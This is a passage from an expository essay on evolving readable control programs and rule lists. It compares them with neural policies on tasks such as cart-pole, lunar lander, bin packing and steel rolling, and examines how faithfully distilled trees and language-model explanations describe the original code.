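Robby's code probably contains some of each. Robby has no memory, and on an empty grid all the squares away from the walls look alike to it. On those squares, a fixed code can only send it in a straight line or have it wander at random until it reaches a wall. Any code that sweeps the grid systematically must therefore use the walls as landmarks, and any code that returns to a can it no longer sees must use something on the grid as a reminder. A good human designer would probably arrive at some version of both tricks. But nothing in the task seems to require a robot that walks into the wall in the south-east corner, or one that leaves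 a can in exactly 26 particular situations.

One could test this by writing a code with the eight genes of the sweep, a one-line rule for markers and an instruction to approach any visible can. If it scored close to 480, the other hundred or so genes would add little. If it scored 440, one could restore the evolved exceptions in order of value and see how many it took to recover the missing 40 points. With five exceptions the code would still be a short set of rules, but needing sixty would suggest that the strategy consists mainly of exceptions. A poor score for one short code would not rule out a better one, and there are far too many short codes to try them all. A genetic algorithm could also miss a good one, as the one that Qin and colleagues used missed simpler and better networks only a few deletions away.

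## Can evolution be steered towards readable rules, and what does that cost?

A genetic algorithm favours short codes only if its designers build that preference in. They can restrict the genome to forms that people can read, such as rules, decision trees or short programs. They can also subtract points for length, or keep the best code found at each size and let a person choose. Most attempts to evolve readable codes combine these methods. The results often score as well as a neural network on simple control tasks, but they compare less well on harder ones.

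### Restricting the genome

The Navy's SAMUEL could produce only if-then rules, and at most 32 of them, because its genome could not express anything else. *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2020) gets a similar guarantee from a small grammar. A tree has the form "if condition, then action, else action", where an action can be another tree and a condition compares one sensor reading with a constant. The genome is a list of numbers, each of which selects one of the options that the grammar allows at that point. Any mutation therefore still produces a tree that a person can trace from top to bottom.

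Evolution chooses only the questions in the tree, while Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, chooses the action at the end of each branch. It estimates the reward that follows each action there and settles on the one with the highest estimate. This gives the search more information than a single total score. On the lunar lander task, in which a program lands a simulated spacecraft, the combination succeeded in all ten runs, while evolution alone succeeded in six.

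A restricted genome can't express every behaviour, so it may exclude the best ones. Custode and Iacca's results on the cart-pole task show how. A cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right, and it has four readings: its own position x and speed v, the pole's angle θ and the pole's turning speed ω. One of their best trees tells the cart to push left if ω is below 0.074 and θ is below 0.022, and otherwise to push right. The researchers also tried a grammar whose conditions compare a weighted sum of all the readings with a constant. One of the best trees of this kind has a single condition, and pushes right if

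$$0.274x + 0.543v + 0.904\theta + 0.559\omega > 0.169.$$

Both trees balanced the pole for all 500 steps of the standard test. In a longer test of 10,000 steps, the ten trees that compare single readings averaged between 689 and 5,846 steps. Eight of the ten trees that use weighted sums lasted all 10,000 steps every time, and the other two averaged more than 9,000.

The weighted sum works better because the right push depends on how the readings offset one another. A pole that leans to the right but is swinging back needs a different push from one that leans just as far and is still falling. A condition on one reading can only divide situations along a line parallel to an axis, so a tree of such conditions has to approximate a slanted boundary in steps, and each extra step needs another rule. A designer who insists on simple conditions may therefore get a worse code or a longer one.

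### Charging for length

A price on length is known in genetic programming as parsimony pressure. The simplest version is

$$\text{adjusted fitness} = \text{score} - k \times \text{size},$$

where size is usually the number of nodes in the program (its operations, variables and constants) and k is the number of points that the designers are willing to give up to make it one node shorter. Suppose program A scores 100 with 60 nodes and program B scores 96 with 12. Their adjusted scores are 100 − 60k and 96 − 12k, so B wins when 48k is greater than 4, which means when k exceeds 4/48, or about 0.083. At a price of 0.05, A leads by 97 to 95.4. At 0.1, B leads by 94.8 to 94.

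The formula also works against bloat, since a line that never runs adds to a program's size and nothing to its score.

The best code for Robby depends on how many points are deducted for each rule. Before any deduction, the evolved table scores 486 with 128 rules, counting each gene that can apply as one rule, and Mitchell's handwritten code scores 346 with six. The handwritten code comes out ahead once the penalty exceeds 140/122, or about 1.15 points per rule, which is little more than a tenth of the reward for one can. Above about 69 points per rule, the best code is a single rule that makes Robby stand still.

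The designers must also decide what to count as complexity. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, evolved short equations and gave each kind of element its own weight: 1 for a variable, a constant, an addition or a multiplication, 2 for a division, and 5 for an "if". Under these weights, 2v + x has a complexity of 5. Hein and colleagues suggest that the engineers who will use the equations should set the weights, since they know which elements they find easy to accept.

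A badly chosen measure of complexity can favour the less readable code. Custode and Iacca used a published formula that estimates how hard a mathematical expression is to interpret. It gives the cart-pole tree with two simple comparisons a complexity of 35.6 and the weighted sum 24.1, so a penalty based on this formula would favour the weighted sum. Yet Custode and Iacca call the tree with two comparisons extremely easy to interpret, while they need a long derivation to explain what the weighted sum does.

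### Keeping the best code of every size

A penalty on length can miss a good compromise. Suppose program C scores 97 with 40 nodes. It is shorter than A and scores higher than B, so some people would prefer it to both. But C beats B only if the penalty per node, k, is below 1/28 (about 0.036), and beats A only if k is above 3/20 (0.15). No value of k satisfies both conditions, so C never wins.

The alternative is to search for the whole set of best trade-offs, called the Pareto front. A code belongs to the front if no other code is at least as good in both score and size and better in one of them. A, B and C all belong to it. Hein and colleagues had their algorithm return the best equation at each level of complexity, so an engineer could see how many points each extra term added.

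A related technique, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. *Quality Diversity Evolutionary Learning of Decision Trees* (Ferigo, Custode and Iacca, 2023) uses a grid with one axis for the complexity of the code and another for how varied its behaviour is. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an LLM-driven system, can do something similar. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve's selection balances the score against diversity in features such as program length and code complexity, to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. Short programs survive because they are different, and a person still has to decide whether to use one.

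### Rule lists and trees on standard tasks

*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) combined all three methods. Its genome is an ordered list of rules with a maximum length. Each rule consists of one or more comparisons, such as "angle above −0.02", and an action, and the program follows the first rule that fits. The fitness function subtracts a penalty for every comparison, and a grid keeps the best list for each combination of rule count and average threshold size. The population held 200 lists, and each evaluation ran a list for five episodes.

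They compared the results with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, on three standard tasks. In mountain car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it loses a point for every step. In acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum must swing its tip up to a target height.

| Task | Evolved rules | Score of the rules | Score of the DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
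| Cart-pole | 1 rule, 2 comparisons | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain car | 5 rules, 7 comparisons | −88.7 | −108.2 |
| Acrobot | 3 rules, 7 comparisons | −75.1 | −94.2 |

On these figures, readability does not lower the scores and even raises them. The search also took less than 90 seconds on each task, compared with one to nine minutes for the DQN. But the scores come from single runs that Shahnazari and colleagues describe as typical, and the printed rules for mountain car raise doubts about the score of −88.7.

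The first of the five rules is to push right if the car is moving right. The third covers every position beyond 0.30, and the fourth is to push left at any position below 0.60. Any car not covered by the first three rules is therefore covered by the fourth, and the fifth never applies. The second and third rules cover only the far right of the track, where in practice they also push left. The whole list therefore amounts to pushing in the direction the car is already moving, and pushing left if it is standing still.

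Hein and colleagues had found the same instruction as the simplest equation that gets the car up the hill. In one of Custode and Iacca's experiments, a tree that must have had a single comparison averaged −119 over its test episodes. If Shahnazari's rules were tested on as many episodes, they would probably score much closer to −119 than to −88.7, and the lead over the DQN would disappear. The redundant rules also survived despite the penalty on comparisons. Such a penalty only works if the search runs for long enough, and this one probably failed because the run stopped after seven generations, as soon as it had found a high score. (The acrobot list contains the same comparison twice in one rule.)

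Custode and Iacca's evidence is stronger because they evolved trees in ten separate runs and tested each one on 100 new episodes. On mountain car, their best tree has six comparisons and averaged −101.7, compared with −104.6 for the best neural network they list. The lunar lander task counts as solved at an average of 200 points. All ten runs solved it, averaging 246, and the best tree scored 272. Only one of the neural networks they list scored higher, at 278, and its complexity score was about 4,000 times the tree's.

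The lunar lander result is less impressive than it looks. Six of the networks on the list scored between 200 and 202, presumably because their programmers stopped training once the task counted as solved. Comparing the tree with them shows that a tree can solve the task, but not that it can match a network trained for as long as possible. The tree is also small but not very readable. It has only four tests, but each uses a weighted sum of all eight readings of the spacecraft's position, motion and legs, so a reader has to follow 32 weights. The researchers could not get satisfactory results from trees that tested one reading at a time.

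### When the simple code wins

Hein and colleagues at Siemens wanted to control industrial plants such as gas and wind turbines, where experimenting on the real machine is too risky. They trained a neural network on records of past operation to predict how the system responds, then evolved their equations inside this model. For comparison, they trained a neural policy (a network that picks the actions) inside the same model.

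Their hardest test was the industrial benchmark, a simulation with delayed effects, noise and hidden variables. The controller adjusts three settings and loses points for the resources the plant consumes and for wear, which counts three times as much. In the learned model, the neural policy did better than the typical evolved equation, as one would expect given its complexity of 43,617. On the benchmark itself, however, equations with a complexity of 11 or more outperformed the neural policy.

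The researchers attribute this to the network's flexibility, which let it adapt to errors in the learned model, while a short equation had too few parts to do so. They saw the same reversal on the cart-pole task. SAMUEL's plans had also adapted to quirks of their simulator, so the Navy team made the simulator less regular. Limiting a controller's size is another defence, and it matters most for machines that engineers can't train in the real world, which include most of the dangerous ones.

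Hein and colleagues also tried evolving equations to imitate an already trained neural policy, which takes less computation than evolving them for performance. This worked on mountain car, where the network's behaviour is simple, but failed completely on the industrial benchmark. Equations evolved for their own performance could do well without resembling the network, whereas imitation rewards matching the network's individual actions without accounting for which small errors will ruin the result.

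### Programs written by a language model

LLM-driven evolution tends to produce code with named variables and ordinary conditions, because the language model learned from code that people wrote. But nothing in the loop keeps the programs short unless the designers add it. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program on mathematical tasks was typically a third longer than the starting program and had 70% more numerical constants. On the competitive programming tasks, where the starting programs were already long, size hardly changed. The extra constants are a problem for readers because a line such as "if speed is above 0.37" is easy to read but doesn't show why the threshold is 0.37, and the search may have kept that number only because it happened to score well.

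Readable programs can also overfit. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the competitive programming results on the contest judges' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, meaning that their public scores rose without a matching gain on the private tests. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests while its public score went up.

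The lunar lander program by Guo and colleagues is the usual example of performance lost to readability. It succeeded, meaning it scored at least 200 points, in 70% of episodes against a neural network's 60%, but its average score was 70 points lower. If the percentages come from ten episodes each, the standard error of their difference is about 21 percentage points, twice the difference itself. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take roughly 350 episodes for each controller.

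The 70-point difference in average reward is more informative, and Custode and Iacca's work suggests a cause. The excerpt that Guo and colleagues print divides the descent into three phases by height. High up, for instance, the program fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 and a side engine if it tilts by more than 0.05. Nearly every condition tests a single reading, as in the trees that failed in Custode and Iacca's experiments. Trees that used weighted sums of readings averaged 246 on an earlier version of the task. The preference for simple thresholds probably caused the loss, and the program would likely score higher, but be harder to follow, if it combined its readings.

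Guo and colleagues report that when they extended the search from about 45 language model calls to 200, the program shrank from 80 lines to 59 and the reward more than doubled.

Purnananda, Wruck and Guo (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging and Vehicle-to-Grid Energy Optimization*, evolved a program that decides every five minutes whether an electric car should charge, sell power back to the grid or do nothing. The simulation used data from one household in New South Wales. The evolved program is 15 lines long and earned 118% of the profit of a rule-based controller written by experts (3.15 units against 2.66). The researchers used a different baseline, 8.865, for their other methods.

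They did not test a neural policy, but when they let a language model make the decisions live, it earned 190% of the 8.865 baseline. The readable program was measured against a different baseline, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but it probably did much worse. But the researchers estimated that evolving the program cost only about $0.20, compared with $8 to $10 for a single episode of live decisions.

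The researchers credit the evolved program with using the 24-hour price forecast to charge before expensive periods, but their printed example doesn't take a forecast as input. It charges only if power is cheap, the battery is below 80% and the car will not leave for more than 150 minutes. A car with an almost empty battery and two hours until departure would not charge, even though the researchers told the language model to prioritise charging whenever the battery falls below 20%. A reader can find this fault in the 15 lines of code, but it would be very hard to find in a network's weights.

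### Proving things about steel rolling

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, studied a task closer to industrial practice. A mill rolls a hot steel slab thinner in a series of passes, for example from 100 mm to 10 mm. For each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait beforehand and how fast to roll. It aims to give the steel the right final temperature and grain size while staying within the mill's force and torque limits. A language model wrote the controllers as Python programs and improved them using feedback from a physics simulator. Each run refined one program at a time instead of breeding a population, but the loop otherwise resembles LLM-driven evolution.

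In 52 runs, the best program averaged 55.5 points on the eight scenarios used in the search, while a controller with three simple handwritten rules averaged 41.0. On a wider set of 81 scenarios the figures were 60.9 and 46.7, but the evolved program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times and the handwritten one four times. The fitness function penalised these violations without forbidding them, so a program could still score well if it gained enough points elsewhere. Siboni and colleagues say a more careful handwritten controller could narrow the gap in points. They chose not to compare their programs with a neural network, so the experiment can't show how much performance is lost by requiring readable programs.

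Siboni and colleagues showed that short programs can be checked automatically. Their audit includes Z3, a tool that can prove statements about a program for every valid input. Z3 proved that none of their 174 programs would ever roll the steel too thin, exceed the permitted reduction or specify a negative one. The audit typically took a twentieth of a second per program. The researchers found and fixed faults in the audit, including one that had led an early version to "prove" another property for 63 programs by mistake.

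The best program nevertheless failed on 5 of 42 scenarios outside the range of the search. In one of them, the slab has to go from 100 mm to 2 mm. The program rolls it to 5.400015 mm, which leaves 3.400015 mm to remove. The mill allows at most 3.4 mm in one pass, so the rule for the final pass doesn't apply, because the remaining reduction is 15 billionths of a metre too large. Another rule then requests a pass of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignores because it is less than 1 mm. The slab is unchanged, so the program repeats the request until the episode ends.

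The proofs were correct, but they covered only harmful actions, so a controller that does nothing passes all three. Once the researchers had traced the fault to one branch of the program, they could write a one-line requirement that would have caught it. They also tried a remedy that doesn't depend on finding each fault: they kept four programs with different strengths, ran all four in the simulator for each new job and used the best result. One such group completed 41 of the 42 scenarios and another completed all of them. This makes the system more reliable, but predicting what it will do now requires understanding four programs and the simulator used to choose among them.

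### A scheduling rule in daily use

The best-known readable code from LLM-driven evolution runs in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a simple rule for Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines. The rule had been in use for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise have been wasted. AlphaEvolve tested its candidates in a simulator of the data centres, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve*.

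Google DeepMind counts readability among the rule's practical benefits, along with being easy to debug, predict and deploy. Engineers have good reason to prefer a short program to a neural policy that performs equally well, because they have to repair the scheduler when it fails. The 0.7% gain is relative to Google's previous scheduling, so it doesn't measure how a neural scheduler would have done. But it is the only result here from a machine in service, and more than a year of use is better evidence than a simulated score. Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a commercial product, which became generally available in July 2026, according to Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google.

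### Where the cost appears

| Task | Readable code | Its result | Opaque alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (Custode and Iacca) | one weighted sum of 4 readings | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain car (Custode and Iacca) | six comparisons | −101.7 | −104.6 |
| Industrial benchmark (Hein and colleagues) | short equations | better | worse |
| Lunar lander (Custode and Iacca) | four weighted sums of 8 readings | 272 | 278 |
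| Lunar lander (Guo and colleagues) | 59 lines, mostly simple thresholds | 144 | 214 |
| Car charging (Purnananda and colleagues) | 15 lines | 118% of a baseline | 190% of another baseline |

Readable rules perform as well as unreadable ones, or nearly so, when a few meaningful measurements are enough to choose the action. They can even perform better when the code will work in a different environment from the one it was trained in. On the lunar lander, they lose about 2% of the score if weighted sums count as readable and about a third if they don't. These are all average scores, which can hide rare but severe failures, as they did for the cart-pole trees until someone ran them for 10,000 steps.

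Results were more mixed when the machine had to interpret images. Custode and Iacca (2022) evolved readable systems for Atari games, with one part to extract features from the screen and another to reason about them. These systems matched neural networks in the standard setting, but their performance fell when the game repeated the player's actions for a random number of frames, which makes events harder to predict. Real roads and skies are less predictable than a video game, so this drop is probably a better guide to what autonomous vehicles would face than the cart-pole results.

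Some users will not accept even a modest loss of performance. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, Genetti and colleagues (2025) evolve decision trees, but cite a study which concluded that a readable model's weaker performance may be unacceptable where late deliveries are expensive. The argument is stronger where worse performance means injuries, provided that the opaque system actually performs better.

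None of these tasks is safety-critical in the sense that people could die if the code fails. Steel rolling comes closest, because exceeding a mill's limits can damage it, and the evolved program exceeded them more often than the handwritten one. SAMUEL and ALPHA evolved readable rules for more dangerous situations, in missile and combat simulations from military research. But nobody has published a comparison of those rules with a neural network trained for the same task, so they don't show how much performance is lost by keeping rules readable either.

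The cart-pole program receives the pole's angle as a number, but a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians from camera images. Waymo uses neural networks for that. Designers could evolve a short list of rules for what the car does after it detects a pedestrian, and evidence from simple control tasks suggests those rules might lose little performance. People could then read why the car braked or failed to brake for a pedestrian it had detected, but they would still have to trust the detection.

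## Does readable code, or an explanation added later, give understanding?

FunSearch's developers wrote that the programs it evolves "tend to be interpretable", and two of their examples were rules for packing items into bins. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, checked this by trying to work out what the two rules do and why they beat the standard methods.

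### Eleven lines, then three

Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity without knowing what will come next, using as few bins as possible. Both evolved rules score every bin and put the item into the one with the highest score. An empty bin is always available. The usual baseline is best fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

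FunSearch evolved the first rule, c12, for bins of capacity 150 and items with sizes between 20 and 100. The rule has eleven lines, each setting the score for a range of leftover space.

| Space left once the item is in | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.98 |
| 19 to 20 | 0.98 |
| 21 | 0.98 |
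| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin has at least 50 units left after any item, so it scores 0.99. A bin with 8 to 21 units left scores less than that, so it is never chosen. Six of the eleven lines only assign these lower scores, and five of those six could be deleted because the line for 21 would then cover the whole range.

The remaining rule fills a bin almost completely or leaves at least 22 units free, and it opens a new bin if it can do neither. This makes sense because the smallest item is 20 units. A bin with 15 units left can never take another item, so a tenth of it is wasted. The rule used about 2% fewer bins than best fit in tests with 500 items. With fewer than 90 items it did worse, probably because too few items arrive to fill the bins it has left open.

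The second rule, c14, is for bins of 100 and items that cluster around 40. It has only three working lines. The first computes

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(b-c)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3},$$

where s is the item's size, b is the room in the bin before the item goes in, and c is the bin's full capacity. The second line makes this number negative for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. The third subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

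The first two lines would choose an exact fit if there is one and otherwise open a new bin. The third makes the choice depend on the order in which the bins are listed, because it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it. For example, an item of 50 could go into any of three bins with 60, 75 and 100 free, listed in that order, where the last is empty. After the second line their scores are −33.5, −14.8 and −4.1. The subtraction turns these into −33.5, 18.7 and 10.7, so the item goes into the bin with 75 free. If the first two bins swap places in the list, the bin with 75 free scores −14.8, the one with 60 free scores −18.7, and the empty one scores 29.4. The rule now opens a new bin, although the item and the bins are the same.

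Herrmann and Pallez conclude that reading the code gets no further than this third line. They then ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with worst fit, which puts the item into the emptiest bin already in use. The two usually chose the same bin, but where worst fit would leave less than about 20 units free, c14 tended to open a new bin. So c14 roughly follows the same principle as c12, although the number 20 appears nowhere in its code. This summary is only approximate, since in the example with the swapped bins it would wrongly put the item into the bin with 75 free.

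The analysis took expertise in scheduling and several rounds of experiments, and they describe only the successful ones. They concluded that a complete black box would have needed the same work. By their definition, a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. c14 doesn't meet that definition, even though it has only three lines and hardly any variables.

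### Two numbers instead

Having found the principle, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If the item would leave a bin with a or less free, put it into the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that would still have more than about b free.
3. If there is none, open a new bin.

On c12's own test, with a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used 2.71% fewer bins than best fit and 0.71% fewer than c12. On c14's test, with a = 1 and b = 21, it beat best fit by 3.39% and c14 by 0.12%. The margin over c14 is tiny, and a and b were chosen by trying many pairs and keeping the best, but c14's complexity still seems to have brought no benefit. Tuning a and b takes a few minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch made millions of calls to a language model.

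Herrmann and Pallez also tried other distributions of item sizes. The evolved rules did badly on these, and the two-number rule still did better. The comparison gave the two-number rule an advantage, because they chose a and b afresh for each distribution but did not evolve new versions of c12 and c14. They acknowledge that their own rule is just as specialised once its numbers are fixed. But someone who knows what b is for can guess a good value, a little above the smallest item likely to arrive, and nobody could adjust c14 in this way.

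Herrmann and Pallez concede that the evolved rules probably helped by showing that a rule better than best fit existed. FunSearch's developers had suggested that researchers would examine evolved programs for ideas, and here that worked, though the idea came from watching the programs run.

### Three experts read a routing program

Experts found programs from a system that plans delivery routes easier to understand. *VRPAgent* (Hottung, Berto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of routes, then repeatedly removes a few customers and puts each back at the cheapest available place. A language model writes the C++ code that decides which customers to remove and in what order to put them back, and a genetic algorithm selects among the versions, with a small penalty for each line of code. On problems with 1,000 or 2,000 customers, the evolved code's routes were 0.1% to 0.3% shorter or cheaper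 than those from the best handwritten method.

The winning programs had no comments, so the team had a language model reorganise and annotate them, and checked that the programs still performed as well. Three of the team's own members, with 18, 15 and 8 years of experience in writing such methods, then read the new code and found it well structured and easy to follow. Each program mixes mostly familiar tricks and picks among them at random at each step. The experts thought a few of the combinations were new.

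One criterion was whether anyone knows why the code works well. The experts' individual comments barely address this, and Hottung and colleagues write that they can't fully answer it. They also warn that the exercise "is not a scientific study". The experts were judging their own team's system, and nobody asked them to predict what the code would do or what would happen if someone changed it.

The team made such changes itself, removing one component at a time and rerunning the program on 500 problems. The basic program has eight rules for ordering customers. Removing any one of three made the routes longer, removing any one of four others made no detectable difference, and removing the remaining one slightly improved the result. In the version for deliveries with time windows, only one of the ten ordering rules had a detectable effect.

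These tests give a rough check on the experts' reading. One expert had singled out two scoring methods as possibly new. The first measures how close a removed customer is to the other removed customers, and deleting this method lengthened the routes by about 0.01%. The second combines five measurements of a customer. The expert called it "well-motivated", but the program did just as well without it. The expert correctly understood what each part does, but reading the code didn't show which parts the program needs. The tests can't fully show this either, because two rules may compensate for each other, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both would. The same problem of epistasis prevents a gene-by-gene account of Robby.

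### Putting an evolved rule into words

If experts struggle to understand the code, a language model might explain it to them. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) evolves formulas that decide which job a factory machine should take next. These grow into deeply nested expressions, so once evolution has finished, ChatGPT 4.0 turns the best formula into a plain-English report.

Xu and colleagues planned to assess these reports for clarity and for fidelity to the formula, but they give no measurements. They print one sample, in which the model describes some formulas used as input to the search. Under a heading about slack, the spare time a job has before it is due, the model describes one formula with the phrase "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". That formula contains transport time, processing time and queue lengths, but neither slack nor the due date. Another formula subtracts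 a queue length from itself, which always gives zero, and the description doesn't mention this. A factory manager who relied on this report would believe that the first formula takes deadlines into account.

Comments inside evolved code can be wrong in the same way. Herrmann and Pallez reproduce a third bin-packing rule, from a system called Evolution of Heuristics. One line adds 0.8 to the score of a bin that would still have more than three times the item's size free, and 0.3 to the score of any other bin. According to the comment beside it, this line is there "to penalize large bins". But the rule picks the bin with the highest score, so the line favours them.

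Current language models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind than ChatGPT 4.0 did, but a reader can't tell whether an explanation is correct by how well it reads. Several groups have therefore built automatic checks. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) reports that language models explaining evolved formulas tend to round coefficients and leave out terms in which variables interact. To correct this, it uses one language model agent to explain the formula in words and another to rebuild a formula from those words. A program then compares the numbers that the two formulas produce. If they differ too much, the first agent writes a more detailed explanation.

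Custode and Iacca's cart-pole rule shows why rounding matters. It pushes the cart right if 0.274x + 0.543v + 0.904θ + 0.559ω is more than 0.169. Someone might explain it by rounding the weights to 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 and the threshold to 0.2. If the pole leans right by θ = 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and the other three readings are zero, the real rule computes 0.181 and pushes right, which brings the cart back under the pole. The rounded rule computes 0.18, which is below 0.2, and pushes left, so the pole falls.

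*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) applies a similar approach to learned controllers, extracting rules from the explanation and testing whether they are correct. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes an audit of explanations in education that checks whether the contributions cited for an estimate add up to it, whether the cited factors are the influential ones, and whether the recommended action is the right one. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a test closer to interpretability as defined at the start. A language model reads an explanation and predicts what the system will do in new situations, and the explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

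All these checks would have caught the missing slack term or something like it. They show that the words contain the right information, at least for a language model. Only a test with people can show whether a factory manager could make the same predictions from the same words.

A faithful explanation also can't be arbitrarily short. If a second agent can rebuild the whole formula from an explanation, the explanation contains everything in the formula and may be as hard to understand. Herrmann and Pallez avoided this problem because the packing task had a short solution, so they could discard most of c14. When a task has no short solution, any short explanation leaves something out.

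### A simple copy of a complicated code

Another way to explain a finished code is to fit a simpler one to its decisions. Researchers call this distillation, or rule extraction when the simpler code is a set of rules. The method needs only the original's decisions, so it works on both evolved codes and networks trained by gradient descent. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a well-known version that turns a neural network into a decision tree.

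The network first plays the game while a program records each situation and the action the network chose. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records, and then the tree plays. Its mistakes lead it into situations that the network rarely meets, so the program adds what the network would have done there to the records and fits a new tree. After many rounds, the program keeps the best tree.

Bastani and colleagues also showed why the copy shouldn't simply aim to agree with the original as often as possible. Imagine a corridor with a large prize down a side passage near its left end and an almost equally large one at its right end. The expert goes left and turns into the passage. One copy always goes left. It matches the expert at every step except the turn, misses the passage and wins nothing. Another copy always goes right. It disagrees with the expert almost everywhere and wins nearly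 as much. VIPER therefore gives each situation s a weight,

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where V(s) is the reward the network expects from carrying on as usual and Q(s, a) is what it expects if it first takes action a. The weight is large where a wrong move would be costly. With this weighting, a tree with 769 nodes played the video game Pong perfectly, while a tree fitted for plain agreement needed 7,967.

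The copies vary greatly in size. Three nodes were enough for a version of cart-pole, and 31 for a simplified Pong in which the opponent is a wall. The copy for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned about 4% less reward than the network it copied. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace any single decision of a deep VIPER tree but can't work through the whole tree to foresee its choices. Robby's 243 digits are readable in the same limited sense.

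Like the network, the 31-node tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in tests, keeping the ball in play until the time limit. But the proof tool Z3 found a starting position from which the tree loses. If the ball starts near the edge, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The network didn't have this fault, so someone who used the tree to explain the network would have given a false warning, and might have missed faults that the network does have.

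Bastani and colleagues wanted the tree to replace the network, and for that purpose the difference hardly matters. They added one node to correct the fault, then used Z3 to prove that the new tree, which is the code that will run, never loses. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the proof doesn't apply to the network, and how well the tree explains the network depends on how closely the two agree.

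### Ninety-nine per cent agreement

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a copy or explanation agrees with the original. Robby's marker rule, for example, had a one-line summary that matched 47 of 64 situations, a fidelity of 73% if every situation counts equally. Much higher figures can still hide a serious failure. Suppose that a share d of a machine's decisions is dangerous, and that the copy agrees with the original in a share F_d of those and F_o of the ordinary ones. Its overall fidelity is

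$$F = d\,F_d + (1-d)\,F_o.$$

If half a per cent of decisions are dangerous, 100,000 decisions include 500 dangerous ones. A copy that is wrong about all 500, and about another 500 ordinary decisions, still agrees with the original in 99,000 cases. Its fidelity is 99%, but it is useless for the cases people would want explained.

Overall agreement above 99.5% would rule out complete failure in the dangerous cases, but guaranteeing 90% agreement there would require 99.95% overall. Testing the dangerous decisions separately is more practical. If the copy agrees on all of about 300 such decisions, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it agrees at least 99% of the time in dangerous cases. Finding 300 by random sampling would take around 60,000 decisions.

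But a separate test requires someone to know which decisions are dangerous, and nobody knew about the losing position in simplified Pong until Z3 found it. VIPER's weights don't solve this, because they come from the network's own estimates. If those estimates miss a danger, that situation gets no extra weight when the copy is trained.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, on explaining systems trained by reinforcement learning. Of these, 34 fit a simple copy to an opaque controller, half of them using decision trees, and another 54 build a readable controller from the start. The field has no agreed way to compare its methods, and only 55 of the 238 papers that deal directly with explanation tested their method on users. For most of these methods, then, there is no evidence either way on whether people understood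 the machine better afterwards.

### A person with a computer, or with an AI model

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen suggested that a person and a computer together might understand a code that the person alone can't. Their suggestion is more plausible now that AI models can read a program, run experiments on it and answer questions. The study of c14 supports it to some extent. Nobody could see from the code what the rule was doing, but two people with a simulator worked out enough to write a better rule. An AI model could probably do much of that investigation itself.

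People tend to overestimate how much such help improves their understanding. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 participants rated how well they understood code they had written and code a language model had generated for them. Eighteen gave both the same rating and twelve rated their own code higher, but in interviews all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated code less well. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that such self-assessments are unreliable. That study asked programmers about short logical statements of the conditions a program's result must satisfy, which are much simpler than a machine's behavioural code.

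The evidence on explanations is more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a language model's explanations of its own answers help predict its answers in related cases. In one example, a model compares two patients' risk of heart disease, and its choice changes with a patient's age. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

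An evolved formula comes with no explanation, so one always has to be supplied from outside. This need not be a handicap, because another model can read the whole formula and run it repeatedly, whereas it could learn much less from a model's weights. On familiar tasks, however, a language model may explain a game controller from what it already knows about the game, a risk raised in the 2024 work on tree policies. Its explanation of a Pong player could then describe how to play Pong without accurately describing what that player does.

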